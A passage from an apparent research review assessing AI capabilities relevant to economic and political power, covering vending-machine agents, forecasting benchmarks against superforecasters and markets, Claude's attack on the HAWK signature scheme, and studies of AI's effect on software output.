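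Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of real vending machines, including one at Anthropic in a joint experiment called Project Vend. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents choose products, prices and suppliers, and can pay Andon Labs to restock the machines. Distill Intelligence reports that a later agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. That figure does not subtract costs, and Mona lost money on one event for the sake of publicity.

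These shops are useful tests of whether an agent can cope with real customers. They are weaker tests of whether it could build a business from nothing, because people supplied the premises and the machines, and employees of AI companies are unusually willing customers.

### Forecasting world events

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms.

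The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human results stay fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in this objection, but the institute also acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

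A live contest avoids this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining lead is far from statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

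Both comparisons suggest that the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people, but neither shows that they can beat a market. For each question from a prediction platform, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Writing in *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None, including Cassi and the superforecasters, did significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

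The market price is valuable because it combines what many people know. On ForecastBench's index, always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored about 70.9 by copying it. The market is the part of these tests that most resembles a crowd of motivated opponents, and AI has so far only matched it.

A good forecast doesn't guarantee a profit. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed prediction-market trades while keeping the AI forecaster the same. Better rules for choosing trades, deciding how much to bet and limiting risk materially improved the results, though the sample was small.

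Power also requires knowing what would happen after each possible action. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the institute tested AI about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. It found AI significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasting questions. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. An AI could therefore match people at predicting an election and still be worse at choosing a strategy to win it.

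### Research on a signature scheme

AI has had a clearer success in research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it.

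The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing fees. People mainly managed the project and checked computations. They supplied no expertise in cryptography, but they urged the model to keep trying. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt in which a researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve". Another prompt instructed the model to find something worth publishing.

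The weakness that AI helped uncover in HAWK, a cryptographic scheme under review as a possible US standard, was not obvious. HAWK's designers included Leiden University staff, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). PostQuantum.com reports that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

A technical result therefore changed a decision almost at once, because specialists could check the attack and a review already existed to find such weaknesses. No deployed system depended on HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. The case is strong evidence of research ability, but a mathematical problem doesn't adapt when attacked, as a government or a rival company would.

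### Whether the same models lead

One general model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently the most persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and led Vending-Bench 2 for a time. A different Claude model found the HAWK attack. These results fit the general factor in benchmark scores, but the sample is small. The tests compared different sets of models, and the HAWK project had no competitors.

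Specialised systems lead in forecasting, but most of them are general models with added software that searches for news, breaks questions into parts and combines several predictions. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind. His earlier post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, cites an estimate that the added software is worth nine months of progress.

Specialisation therefore has a modest but lasting value. A general model provides most of the ability and may soon match today's specialised systems, but the builders of those systems can then put the new model inside their own software, which can still decide who wins. The *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, based on answers from 39 developers, concludes that such software makes a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models.

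### From more code to more software

Programming shows how much of a gain at one task carries over to the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

With all three generations of AI tools, developers saved 180% more sets of changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions for people to use). In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

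Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which both count equally, this gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI's contribution and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited A would raise it by only 26%.

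The study wasn't a randomised trial, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Ten months after the order, the number of pull requests submitted per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been before.

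The developers' own use of AI accounts for a rise to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase affected everyone at once, and He and colleagues can't tell how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper limit for the industry.

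The two studies are compatible because they measure different stages. The study by He and colleagues counted pull requests, which come in the middle of the process. Demirer and colleagues also found a large increase at that stage, to about 2.5 times the earlier number. He and colleagues did not measure releases, customers or revenue, so the doubling doesn't show that the company produced twice as much value.

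Their results also suggest that local knowledge matters. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. But the newer collections also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

### Missing ability, missing permission or slow institutions

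If a gap exists because AI lacks ability, better models should close it even when nothing else changes. This happened in forecasting, where the professionals' lead over AI on Metaculus almost disappeared in about a year. AI's shortfall on Vending-Bench also looks like a lack of ability.

The evidence from programming is mixed. Demirer et al. found that the effects of AI tools followed the launches of major models. He et al. found no significant extra gain for AI users after any of three launches, but by then almost everyone used AI, which left few non-users to compare them with.

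If permission is the obstacle, the same AI should achieve more when people give it more authority. The company that He and colleagues studied gave AI more authority over code review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests per human reviewer still doubled. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so some of the human review may have been unnecessary. But the data don't cover security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain, which could take years to cause problems.

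Slow institutions should produce a delay that shortens as organisations adapt. The same company took ten months to reach its target, and the benefits grew as developers used AI more. The unused apps are harder to explain, because Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether customers need time to find good new apps or the apps are poor.

The stages of software work that people do now seem to limit AI more than its ability to write code does. Managers chose some of these limits and can reverse them, as they did with code review. In persuasion, AI already outperforms experts within a conversation. The main obstacles are reaching people and keeping the effect from fading, and both favour those who already have an audience.

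The trials provide little evidence about contests in which opponents can take away an AI's access. Debaters had about six weeks to study the issues and learn from the AI, but they couldn't close its account, sue its owner or warn the audience. Most of the trials were short, and people set the goals and could stop the AI at any time. Even in the donation experiment, the AI relied on a charity that people already trusted, a payment system it did not control and researchers who brought it an audience.
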